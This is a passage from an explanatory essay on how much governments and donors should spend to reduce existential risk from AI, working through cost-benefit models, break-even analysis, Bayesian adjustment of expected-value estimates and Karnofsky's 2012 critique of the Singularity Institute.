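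In his August 2025 slides, Jones repeats the simulation results unchanged and describes spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, as easy to justify. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), the published chapter, still concludes in its abstract that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considered. By Lashkari's rule, spending $100 billion a year for ten years would require an effectiveness of about 0.03, which is three times Jones's cautious figure but not an extreme assumption.

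It is unclear whether 0.01 or 0.03 is realistic. Jones chose both the 0.01 and the 50% in his baseline rather than estimating them from any record of what safety spending has achieved. Lashkari puts question marks beside the 0.01. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) makes the same complaint. The commenter adds that people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse, and fears that spending $100 billion a year might do harm. Jones's formula does not allow for spending that raises the risk. Models of research returns try to replace the assumption about effectiveness with something firmer. Without such a model, the budget that the formula produces depends mostly on a guess.

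### A package that has to pass a test

Shulman and Thornley ask whether one package of measures would be worth its cost to the United States, not what level of spending would be best. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take its probability from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is spread evenly. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

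Spreading the risk evenly over time is a simplification. The risk this decade is higher than average if very capable AI arrives soon, and lower if it takes fifty years. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the worst of the AI and pandemic risk may be more than a decade away, though the world may be better prepared by then.

Their package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The items they list come to about $320 billion, most of it for protection against pandemics. About $176 billion would fund the measures in a White House budget request, such as prototype vaccines and better protective equipment, and $122 billion would fund a network that monitors waterways and sewage for new pathogens. Nuclear measures would cost up to $10 billion, as would AI safety and governance.

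Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. That would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points and save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting the benefit at 7% a year, the highest rate that US regulators use, reduces it to $646 billion, about 1.6 times the cost.

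Every assumption in this cautious version is unfavorable to the package. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-point cut in risk is more likely, which alone raises the ratio above 5. Adding the main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate raises it above 20. They calculate that Americans alive today would receive about 80% of the life-years saved, worth $517 billion in the cautious version, so the package's benefits exceed its cost even without counting people not yet born.

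This calculation uses consistent units, which makes it a sounder guide than Jones's percentages, but the 0.1-percentage-point figure is still a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that, as far as anyone can tell, resemble ours. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may well be, but they have no way to measure the actual proportion.

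The ratio also applies to the whole package, and AI work makes up only about 3% of the listed cost. The pandemic measures are worth funding even without the argument about global catastrophes. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost. Shulman and Thornley have a historical record to draw on for pandemics as bad as Covid-19, which have come about once a century, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. The package could pass its test with a ratio of 5 even if the AI research in it achieved nothing, so a funder who cares mainly about AI research can't use the ratio to justify funding it.

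### Counting people who have not been born

Jones's baseline and the Shulman and Thornley package count only or mostly people alive now. Even a little concern for later generations changes the totals. In one variation, Jones adds a future population the same size as today's, whose members have more years ahead of them because they start from birth. This roughly triples the value of survival and raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. With the units corrected, it raises optimal spending in the baseline from zero to a few percent of GDP, so whether mitigation at a 1% risk is worth paying for depends on whether future people are counted.

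Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, count far more people than that, arguing that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives. Suppose the future would otherwise hold a trillion people, and that each life is worth $10 million. Then a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction is worth $10 trillion, about a third of US GDP. Jones cites two earlier works that used the value of life to argue for spending heavily to prevent extinction, Richard Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004) and Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007).

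On Shulman and Thornley's reading, Matheny counts future lives when working out a project's cost-effectiveness, then compares the result with a threshold from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They object because that threshold reflects what citizens will pay for their own safety. If a government counted a trillion future lives and funded every project that passed the threshold, citizens would be paying for far more than they had agreed to. Shulman and Thornley mention sealed underground colonies, large salaries for researchers to stay away from risky technologies, and cuts to pensions and medical care. A democratic government that tried this would soon lose public support.

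The longtermist calculation also has an internal problem. The people who make it usually think the risk of extinction is high, but if the risk stays high, humanity probably doesn't have a long future to lose. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century. The expected number of centuries that humanity completes is then 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …, which adds up to 4. Eliminating this century's risk would raise the total to 5. If the risk were 1% in every century, eliminating this century's risk would raise the total from 99 to 100. In both cases the expected gain is one century, which is worth having but far smaller than the astronomical figures.

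To get those figures, the risk has to be high now and very low afterwards. If it is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, removing this century's risk gains 200 centuries, compared with one if the risk stayed at 20%. Longtermists can argue that the risk will fall because humanity might learn to control the dangerous technologies, or spread out so that no single disaster could reach everyone. But these are predictions about the next several thousand years, and the value of the research varies 200-fold with them. The argument also depends on the future population being large, its lives being good, and more good lives being better than fewer, and many people reject that last assumption.

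Shulman and Thornley's own proposal gives future people a smaller role. A government could count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of later generations, just as it can count what they would pay to preserve a wilderness they never expect to visit. If each American would pay $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build large refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could start again. They argue that spending more than this would do little, partly because safeguards overlap. Suppose a pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and a 10% chance of causing extinction if it escapes. Halving either chance cuts the overall risk from 1% to 0.5%, but halving the other afterwards cuts it by only another 0.25 percentage points.

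A government deciding whether to fund AI safety research has little use for astronomical estimates of the value of future lives. If saving the lives of people alive today justifies the spending, the estimates don't change the decision. If it doesn't, the case for spending rests on premises that most taxpayers have not accepted. Private donors may give future people as much weight as they like.

### From one person's risk to everyone's

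The value of a statistical life comes from people's choices about risks of around 1 in 10,000. Somebody who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk that small might be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk, which is a hundred times as large, and nobody on an ordinary income could pay $5 million to avoid a 50% risk. Jones partly allows for this with a model in which each further dollar given up hurts more than the last. The problem is smaller for the 0.055-percentage-point cut in Shulman and Thornley's cautious case, which is only five or six times as large as the risks in the wage studies.

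Jones also has to make a bigger assumption, that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of all the individual losses. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger but doubts that his benchmarks can show how much. She compares them with what the United States has spent on deflecting asteroids, which could also wipe out a country or the whole species. By her rough figures, ten years of that effort cost about $3 billion and cut each American's risk of death by about 12 in a million, which implies a value of only $0.75 million per life. Jones's benchmark, adjusted for the ten-year delay, is $7.5 million.

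Governments have not behaved as though they valued protection from extinction at the usual rate, but that doesn't show the rate is wrong. Chevalier suggests that people may really mind extinction less than the sum of the deaths, or that they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge and so put little pressure on politicians. A 2023 Pew survey she cites fits the second explanation better, since only 9% of Americans thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence.

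Surveys also suggest that people's views on extinction are unsettled. In one that Shulman and Thornley report, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Preferences that change this much with the wording are a poor basis for pricing a lower risk of extinction, though most of the change is towards valuing survival more.

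The comparison with Covid-19 gives weaker support. Jones points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk, and that many experts put the danger from AI at least as high. He admits that the analogy has many limitations and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. The loss was also short, while he proposes a decade of spending. Chevalier adds that people who stayed at home were mainly protecting themselves, whereas a country that pays for AI safety protects everyone else about as much as itself. Lashkari notes that the deaths from Covid-19 were visible and the costs of preventing them well defined, and suggests climate change as another parallel. Climate trends are more predictable than those in AI, and the United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on climate change. Neither comparison shows what AI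 safety spending would achieve. At most, they show that a rich country can give up several percent of its income when enough people believe in a danger.

### Charities that save a life for $5,000

Something can be worth its cost and still be a poor use of the money. Charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each. A project that saves an American life for $5 million passes a cost-benefit test that values a life at $10 million, but the same $5 million would save about a thousand lives through those charities. A project that only just passes the test costs about 2,000 times as much per life as they do.

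The gap is narrower when foreign lives count on both sides. Shulman and Thornley's package costs $400 billion and would save 181,500 American lives on their cautious estimate, or about $2.2 million per life. But most of the people killed in a catastrophe with 5 billion deaths would be non-Americans. Cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. The 0.5-point cut they think more likely would bring the cost down to $16,000 per life. That is still about three times the charities' figure, which is based on measured deaths.

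A government can reply that it taxes its citizens largely to protect them, so it decides on catastrophe research alongside road safety and air quality, where it already pays millions of dollars to save a life. For the US government, bed nets in Malawi are not an alternative, because they don't make Americans safer. If AI safety research would save American lives for $2 million each, a government that pays $10 million to save them on the roads has good reason to fund it.

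This reply is strong as long as the government counts only its own citizens. It gets weaker when supporters of the research add the benefit to the rest of the world, which Shulman and Thornley think there is a case for doing. They cite the precedent of US climate policy, which has counted harm to foreigners when estimating the damage from carbon dioxide. But a government that counts foreign lives when it values AI research should also count them when it values foreign aid, which brings back the comparison to $5,000.

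Private donors can't use the reply. They can give to anyone, so they need to compareiing options by whether another $5,000 for safety research saves more than one life in expectation, or does something else they value as highly. They may have good reasons to think it does. The AI part of the package might be much more cost-effective than the rest, the charities could not absorb hundreds of billions of dollars at $5,000 a life, and some donors care a great deal about future generations. The high value that Americans place on their own safety is not a good reason, because it would justify spending up to $10 million to save a life when the donor could save one for $5,000.

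## How much risk a dollar removes, and how little would be enough

To tell whether $5,000 for safety research saves a life, a donor needs to know how much it lowers the risk of catastrophe. That number can't be calculated from a track record. Jones assumed a value for the effectiveness of spending, and Shulman and Thornley assumed a cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points. A funder can try to improve on such guesses by modelling how research problems get solved. Or it can work out the smallest effect that would justify a grant's cost and ask whether the grant is likely to exceed it.

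### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote a series of essays on how to set priorities among problems when even the order of magnitude of the work required is unknown. Building an economical fusion reactor is one such problem, and so is settling the Goldbach conjecture, an old question about prime numbers. Giving a laptop to every child, by contrast, would be expensive, but a planner could estimate the cost from the price of a laptop and the number of children.

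He simplifies by giving each problem a fixed difficulty, *D*. Spending achieves nothing until it reaches *D*, when it solves the whole problem. A funder who doesn't know *D* has to consider a wide range of values, and one who is unsure of even its order of magnitude shouldn't give any tenfold band much more than a 30% probability. The simplest choice is a log-uniform distribution, which gives the same probability to every tenfold band between a lowest plausible difficulty *x* and a highest *y*. If *x* is $1 billion and *y* is $1 trillion, the cost of a solution is equally likely to be between $1 billion and $10 billion, between $10 billion and $100 billion, or between $100 billion and $1 trillion.

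The chance that a total of *z* is enough is then

ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Only the ratio of *z* to *x* matters, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount to the chance of success, here about 10 percentage points. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion helps as much as going from $500 billion to $1 trillion. This is what people mean by logarithmic returns: the next dollar does less good in proportion to the amount that funders have already spent.

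Failure also carries information. If funders have spent *z* and would have recognised a solution, they know that *D* is greater than *z*. The lower part of the range drops out, and the chance that a further sum *a* will succeed becomes

ln((*z* + *a*)/*z*) / ln(*y*/*z*).

Cotton-Barratt also tried a Pareto distribution, a natural choice for someone with no idea of a problem's scale. The chance of success from the next dollar was still proportional to 1/*z*, so that proportionality doesn't depend on the log-uniform assumption.

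The condition about recognising success is hard to meet in AI safety, because nobody can test a method for controlling very capable systems until those systems exist. Money counted as "spent without success" may therefore have paid for a success that nobody could confirm.

### A grant of $100 million

Suppose that a solution to some safety problem costs between $1 billion and $1 trillion, with log-uniform probability, and that funders have spent $4 billion without finding one. A new grant adds $100 million. The chance that it brings the solution is

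ln(4.1/4) / ln(1,000/4) = 0.0247/5.52 = 0.45%.

Suppose also that a solution would halve a 1% risk of extinction. At $10 million a life, cutting the risk of death by 0.5 percentage points for 340 million Americans is worth $17 trillion. The grant's expected benefit is 0.45% of that, or about $76 billion, which is 760 times its cost.

Every input here is assumed, and none comes from data on what safety research has achieved. The table changes them one at a time.

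| Assumed input | Value in the example | Less favourable value | Benefit per dollar after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest plausible cost of a solution | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $540 |
| Money already spent without success | $4 billion | $40 billion | $130 |
| Chance that a solution exists in the range | 100% | 10% | $76 |
| Extinction risk without a solution | 1% | 0.1% | $76 |
| Share of the risk that a solution removes | 50% | 10% | $150 |
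| Value of an American life | $10 million | $7 million | $530 |

The assumed minimum of $1 billion no longer matters, because spending has already passed it. Each of the six changes alone leaves the benefit far above one dollar per dollar spent, but all six together reduce it to 11 cents. Someone who finds each of the less favourable values plausible can't treat the grant as obviously worthwhile.

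In the example, the grant lowers the risk of extinction by 0.45% of 0.5 percentage points, or about 22 in a million. That saves 7,600 American lives in expectation, at $13,000 each. Counting all 8.2 billion people, the cost is about $550 a life, so $5,000 would save nine lives, compared with one at a good charity. This advantage is much more sensitive to the assumptions than the ratio of 760. The cost rises to about $3,200 a life if past spending is $40 billion, or to about $5,500 if the extinction risk is 0.1%.

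### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Charity evaluators had been comparing problems informally before Cotton-Barratt wrote, by asking how large a problem is, how easily it yields to effort, and how few resources it already gets. These questions become a formula when each factor is a ratio:

- importance = good done / percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
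- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollars

When the three factors are multiplied, "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar.

In the example, a 1% chance of a solution counts as 1% of the problem. Importance is then 1% of $17 trillion, or $170 billion for each percentage point. Spending 1% more, which is $40 million, raises the chance of a solution by 0.18 percentage points, so tractability is 0.18. An extra $1 million is 0.025% of the $4 billion already spent. Multiplying gives

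$170 billion × 0.18 × 0.025 = $765 million

for each extra $1 million. This agrees with the earlier ratio of 760, apart from rounding and a slight fall in returns over the course of the grant.

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, reached nearly the same formula without setting out to. If a solution is worth *B* and the next dollar has a chance *k*/*z* of producing it, that dollar is worth *kB*/*z*. Here *B* plays the part of importance, 1/*z* is neglectedness and *k* is tractability. His model also gives tractability a number, which the informal version lacked:

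*k* = *p* / ln(*y*/*z*),

where *p* is the chance of a solution by the time total spending reaches *y*.

The logarithm keeps tractability from varying much. If one problem might need 100 times the resources spent so far and another a million times, the logarithms are 4.6 and 13.8, so for the same *p* the second is only a third as tractable. Importance and neglectedness can easily differ by factors of a thousand. Cotton-Barratt considers the small variation in tractability fortunate, since the amount of work still needed is the hardest thing to guess. He allows two exceptions. A perpetual motion machine is probably impossible, so *p* is close to zero. Sending people to other stars may be possible, but everyone knows that the next million dollars won't do it. Arguments about whether AI alignment is worth funding are often about whether it resembles one of these cases.

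A funder who is unsure about tractability should average the possible effects of a grant rather than the possible costs per percentage point. Suppose $40 million is equally likely to raise the chance of a solution by 1 percentage point or by 0.01 points. The average effect is about 0.5 points. The cost of a percentage point is either $40 million or $4 billion, which averages about $2 billion, and at that price $40 million would buy only 0.02 points. Averaging costs understates the effect 25-fold because the $4 billion case makes up nearly all of the average cost but contributes very little to the average effect. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out this kind of mistake.

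### From one problem to a whole field

A single problem is either solved or not, so its returns are logarithmic only in expectation. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *The law of logarithmic returns* that a field with many problems can show logarithmic returns in its actual results. Suppose a field contains thirty equally valuable problems, of which ten cost about $1 million each, ten about $10 million and ten about $100 million. Researchers who start with the easiest will spend about $10 million on the first ten, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last ten. Each group costs ten times as much as the one before and brings the same benefit.

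This only works if no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Medicine comes close enough to meeting that condition. New drug approvals in the United States have risen roughly in a straight line while spending grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher found the same pattern in counts of first-rate scientific discoveries. The assumption fits alignment less well if one central problem accounts for most of the risk.

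Cotton-Barratt also expects the approximation to break down at the beginning and end of a field. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total in mature fields but with its square root in new ones. Under a square-root law, doubling a field's resources reduces the value of the next dollar by 29%, compared with 50% under logarithmic returns. AI safety is young, so its returns may be falling more slowly than the example implies.

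According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Coefficient Giving tended to treat the returns to its grants as logarithmic by default. For GiveWell in 2021 it used a gentler curve, under which doubling the spending would reduce the value of the next dollar by 23%. The shape of the curve affects how fast a funder should expect its grants to get worse as spending grows, but the funder has to estimate separately how good the first grants are.

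That requires a measured outcome. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of medical research whose total resources grow by 3% a year while healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. Each 3% increase then goes with 0.6 months of extra healthy life, and a funder can use that rate to estimate what more research would do. Safety research has no such measure, so the $100 million example has to rely on the assumed range of costs instead.

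### Break-even analysis

A funder can avoid choosing the range by working backwards from the cost. Economists call this break-even or threshold analysis. Circular A-4, the US government's guidance on analysing regulations, recommends it when an important benefit can't be reliably quantified. The agency works out how small that benefit could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost.

The 2003 version of the circular is now in force. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023, but a January 2025 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directed the Office of Management and Budget to restore it, and the office did so that February. The White House list of budget memoranda showed no later change by July 2026. A related document, Circular A-94, is more relevant to research grants because it covers federal programmes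 instead of regulations. The office's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored the 1992 version of that circular.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once ran the office that reviews federal regulations, defends break-even analysis with cases such as a rule to improve rear visibility in cars. The benefits that the Department of Transportation could price did not cover the costs, but it went ahead because of benefits it could not price. Many of the victims are very young children, sometimes hit by their own parents, and better visibility also makes parking easier. Suppose such a rule costs $500 million, has priced benefits of $300 million and prevents 20 deaths. For the rule to break even, the unpriced benefits would have to be worth $200 million, or $10 million per death on top of the department's standard figure of $9 million. Officials can sensibly debate whether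 a parent's lifelong anguish is worth that much, and the public can see what they concluded.

Sunstein accepts that the method is of little use to an agency that knows nothing about the missing benefit. The agency needs at least a rough upper or lower bound, or a similar case for comparison. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) presents the calculation as a way for analysts to help the president and his appointees, who still make the final decision.

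For the $100 million grant, the threshold is the cost divided by the value of removing the whole risk of death from every American:

$100 million / (340 million × $10 million) = 0.00000003,

or about 3 in 100 million. If the grant lowers the risk of extinction by more than this, it is worth its cost. The calculation needs no assumption about past spending or the difficulty of the problem. Put another way, the grant breaks even if it has one chance in 170,000 of producing a solution that halves a 1% risk.

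A private donor faces a higher threshold. The same $100 million would save 20,000 lives through charities that save one for $5,000. With 8.2 billion people alive, the grant would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 2.4 in a million to save as many lives in expectation. That is 80 times the government's threshold, but still well below the 22 in a million in the modelled example.

### When homeland security failed the test

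Break-even analysis doesn't always favour spending. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States increased its spending on domestic security by more than $1 trillion over ten years. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, asked how many attacks the extra spending would have to stop to be worth the money. Even with assumptions that favoured the spending, it would have had to prevent 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, like the attempted car bombing of New York's Times Square in 2010, each of which would otherwise have succeeded. They concluded that the spending was excessive.

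A defender of the spending could object to the unit. The estimated yearly increase was about $75 billion. If an attack on the scale of 2001 did $200 billion of damage, preventing one every two or three years would cover the cost, and a nuclear bomb in a city could do far more damage than that. But this defence assumes that, without the extra spending, attacks on the scale of 2001 would happen every few years. They did not happen that often in the United States before 2001, when security was much looser.

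This comparison made the test persuasive because terrorist attacks have a recorded frequency, and readers could therefore see that four a day was absurd. No similar record exists for checking a risk reduction of 3 in 100 million. That figure meets Sunstein's condition only if somebody can supply a lower bound on what the research achieves.

### Why a low threshold is not enough

A $1 ticket in a $1 billion lottery breaks even at one chance in a billion, but its actual chance of winning may be lower, and is zero if the draw took place before the ticket was bought. Similarly, a low threshold for a research grant is not evidence that the grant meets it. A supporter can reply that somebody who is 99% sure the grant will achieve nothing should still approve it if, in the remaining 1% of cases, it would lower the risk by more than 3 in a million. This answers doubts about the size of the grant's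 effect, but it still relies on a probability that nobody has measured, and few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between one chance in 170,000 and one in 170 million.

The stakes are also so large that nearly every proposal passes the cost-effectiveness test. A $1 million study needs only one chance in 17 million of producing the solution. Under the assumptions of the main example, the next dollar would return at least $46 at every level of spending up to $1 trillion. The test therefore can't help a funder with $100 million choose between 50 proposals; the funder has to compare them with one another. The threshold is small partly because the grant is small. Ten thousand grants of $100 million would cost $1 trillion, and together they would have to lower the risk by 0.03 percentage points, which is still small but large enough for people to seriously disagree about.

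The most serious objection is that research can raise the risk. It might speed up dangerous capabilities or give a developer false confidence in a model. Suppose a grant will change the risk by 22 in a million, but the funder doesn't know in which direction. A 51% chance that it helps gives an expected benefit of about $1.5 billion, while a 49% chance gives an expected loss of the same size. Because survival is valued so highly, a tiny reduction in risk is enough to justify a grant, but a tiny increase does equally large harm. If a grant costs $100 million and raises the risk by 3 in 100 million, the added risk does about $100 million of harm on top of the wasted money. Break-even analysis should therefore use the net effect, and for many grants it is hard to tell whether that effect is positive.

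### Timing and the supply of researchers

The ratio of 760 depends on an assumption that isn't in the table: that the danger arrives before anyone else spends more. Usually other funders would carry on, and the solution would come a little later without the grant. Cotton-Barratt's fuller model allows for this by valuing each year's advance. He illustrates it with fusion, assuming annual spending of $5 billion, a benefit of $1 trillion a year, and an even chance of success by the time spending has grown a hundredfold. The extra dollar is then worth

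0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6) = $22.

The same reasoning lowers the figure for the safety grant. Suppose other funders spend $1 billion a year for the next 20 years, so that $100 million brings a solution forward by about five weeks. If the 1% risk of extinction is spread evenly over those 20 years, the grant returns about $270 per dollar. If all the risk comes at the end of the period, the grant returns about $130 per dollar, because it matters only if $24.1 billion is enough for a solution and $24 billion is not. These figures leave out ordinary discounting for delay, which would lower them further.

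*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives three reasons to favour early work, all else being equal: nobody knows when each risk will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on these risks later. The advantage is smaller for work that depends on details of systems that don't exist yet, because researchers may have to redo it.

The models also assume that a dollar always buys the same amount of research. A good strategy could make it buy much more. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, studies how uncertainty about a problem's difficulty affects the strategy for solving it, in a model where someone brainstorms approaches. A shortage of people makes a dollar buy less. Suppose a safety researcher costs $200,000 a year, so that spending $100 million in one year would take 500 new researchers. If the field can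 find only 250 qualified people and the rest of the money goes to higher salaries, the grant buys $50 million of research and its benefit falls by half. Economists call the limit on how much money a field can use well its absorptive capacity. A funder can raise that limit by paying to train people first, but this delays the research.

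## When a large expected value should not be believed

The benefit of $760 per dollar for the $100 million grant came from six assumed inputs, and less favourable values for all six cut it to 11 cents. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have argued that funders should mark down a large figure that rests on evidence this weak, and some think funders should occasionally ignore it.

### Weighing an estimate against a prior

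In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues for marking down such estimates. He compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate adjusted for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average score of 3.66. By that formula, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

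The imaginary reviews serve as a prior, a view of how good something is likely to be before anyone has examined it specifically. If the prior and the estimate both follow a bell curve, Bayes's rule (the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence) gives an average of the two, weighting each by one over its variance. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so an estimate with twice the error gets a quarter of the weight. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wrote up the algebra for Karnofsky. Benefit-cost ratios range over many orders of magnitude, so it makes more sense to apply the rule to their logarithms.

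For the $100 million grant, take a prior with a median ratio of 1 and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. About two-thirds of projects would then return between 10 cents and $10 per dollar. Give the estimate of 760 an error of two orders of magnitude, which is not extravagant when less favourable inputs can change the ratio nearly 7,000-fold. The logarithm of 760 is 2.88, so the adjusted logarithm is

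(0 × 1 + 2.88 × ¼) / (1 + ¼) = 0.58,

which corresponds to a median ratio of 3.8. The mean is much higher, at 31, because a few very large possible returns pull it up. About two-thirds of the mean comes from a 6% chance that the ratio is above 100. If no grant could return more than $100 per dollar, the mean would be about 16.

A funder who maximises expected value should use the mean, and the mean depends heavily on the spread of the prior, which nobody has measured for safety research.

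| Spread of the prior | Mean ratio before the estimate | Median after the estimate | Mean after the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| One order | 14 | 3.8 | 31 |
| Two orders | 40,000 | 28 | 5,500 |

In the last row the adjusted mean is seven times the original estimate, so a Bayesian adjustment can raise an estimate as well as lower it. A prior this wide implies that the average project returns $40,000 per dollar, which nobody believes. But sensible people do disagree about differences like the one between the first two rows. David Barry made a similar point in a comment on Karnofsky's post. He began with a published estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, saves a life for about $100, and assumed that this described a charity in the top 5%. A typical charity then saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities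 differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, and for about $260 if they differ by a factor of 10.

A government that requires a ratio above 1 could still approve the grant after the adjustment in the middle row. A private donor who could instead give to a charity that saves a life for $5,000 needs a ratio of about 80, and neither the median of 3.8 nor the mean of 31 is enough. Better evidence could change that. Four independent estimates of 760, each with an error of two orders of magnitude, would have a combined error of one order, which would raise the median to 28 and the mean to about 104. But the estimates would not be independent if all four started from the same survey of AI researchers.

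Karnofsky also objects to the common argument that even if an estimate is 99.99% likely to be wrong, the remaining 0.01% is enough. That discount doesn't depend on how rough the estimate is. In his example, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a claimed value of *X* has an error of *X*. The adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1), so a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 only about 0.001.

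This last result depends on the bell curve and on the error growing in step with the claim. In the logarithmic version with a fixed error, a claim ten times as large raises the adjusted median by 58%. Toby Ord, replying in the comments, agreed that funders should adjust their estimates, but thought neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution was right for cases with extreme stakes. He also pointed out that Karnofsky was criticising badly calculated expected values, and that a funder should still choose the option with the highest correctly calculated one. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* goes further, arguing that a funder should hesitate more when the reasoning behind a probability is shakier, even if the probability is the same. Ord's position seems easier to defend, provided the adjustment includes everything that makes the reasoning shaky. Karnofsky doubted that anyone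 could do this with an explicit formula, and relied on judgement for most of it.

### Why the best-looking proposal disappoints

Choosing the project with the highest estimate creates an upward bias even when each estimate is unbiased. Suppose two projects both return $3 per dollar, and an evaluator's independent estimate for each is equally likely to be $1 or $5. The evaluator picks the project with the higher estimate. At least one estimate is $5 three times out of four, so the winning estimate averages $4, and the funder gets on average $1 less per dollar than estimated.

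Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that it can be substantial. With three options of equal value and estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85. It is smaller when the options' true values differ. For true values one standard deviation apart, the paper reported 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected to 0.54. In that case, the evaluator picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value on average.

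More options make the problem worse. With 30 equally good options, the one chosen falls short of its estimate by about two standard deviations, as Luke Muehlhauser explains in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. If a funder had 50 proposals that would each return exactly $1 per dollar, and its estimates erred by two orders of magnitude, the best-looking proposal would typically appear to return about $30,000 per dollar. A ratio of 760 for a grant picked from a large pile is therefore weaker evidence than the same ratio for a grant chosen at random.

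Smith and Winkler's remedy is again to pull each estimate towards a prior. This lowers the figures without changing their ranking if the estimates are all equally rough, but the ranking can change if some are rougher than others. Under the earlier prior of one order of magnitude, a proposal with an estimated ratio of 1,000 and an error of two orders of magnitude has an adjusted median of 4, while one estimated at 100 with an error of half an order has an adjusted median of 40. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that a paper published a year after Smith and Winkler's independently arrived at a similar method.

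A company that picks investments can compare its forecasts with actual profits and learn how much to discount future forecasts. A safety funder can't do this because it never learns the true cost-effectiveness of what it funds. Avoiding numbers doesn't help either. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that a donor who compares groups by intuition is still picking the highest of several uncertain, possibly biased judgements.

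### The Singularity Institute in 2012

Karnofsky applied this sort of scepticism to AI safety. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked on a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning very capable AI whose goals would be compatible with human ones. In a GiveWell (2010) post, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. The following year, GiveWell (2011) published his exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn wanted research on "tripwires", which would shut an AI system down if it behaved unexpectedly. He granted that nobody could yet assess precisely what such tools were worth, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his concern.

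His full assessment came in 2012. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, raised three objections to the research:

- Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked a proof that an AI system was Friendly, he put the chance of a disastrous result at over 90%, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.
- The institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent, which acts to achieve goals. Karnofsky expected a tool, like a route planner that displays its best answer and leaves the decision to the user, and thought tools much safer.
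- He put the chance that the idea of Friendliness would prove irrelevant or meaningless for future AI at over 90%.

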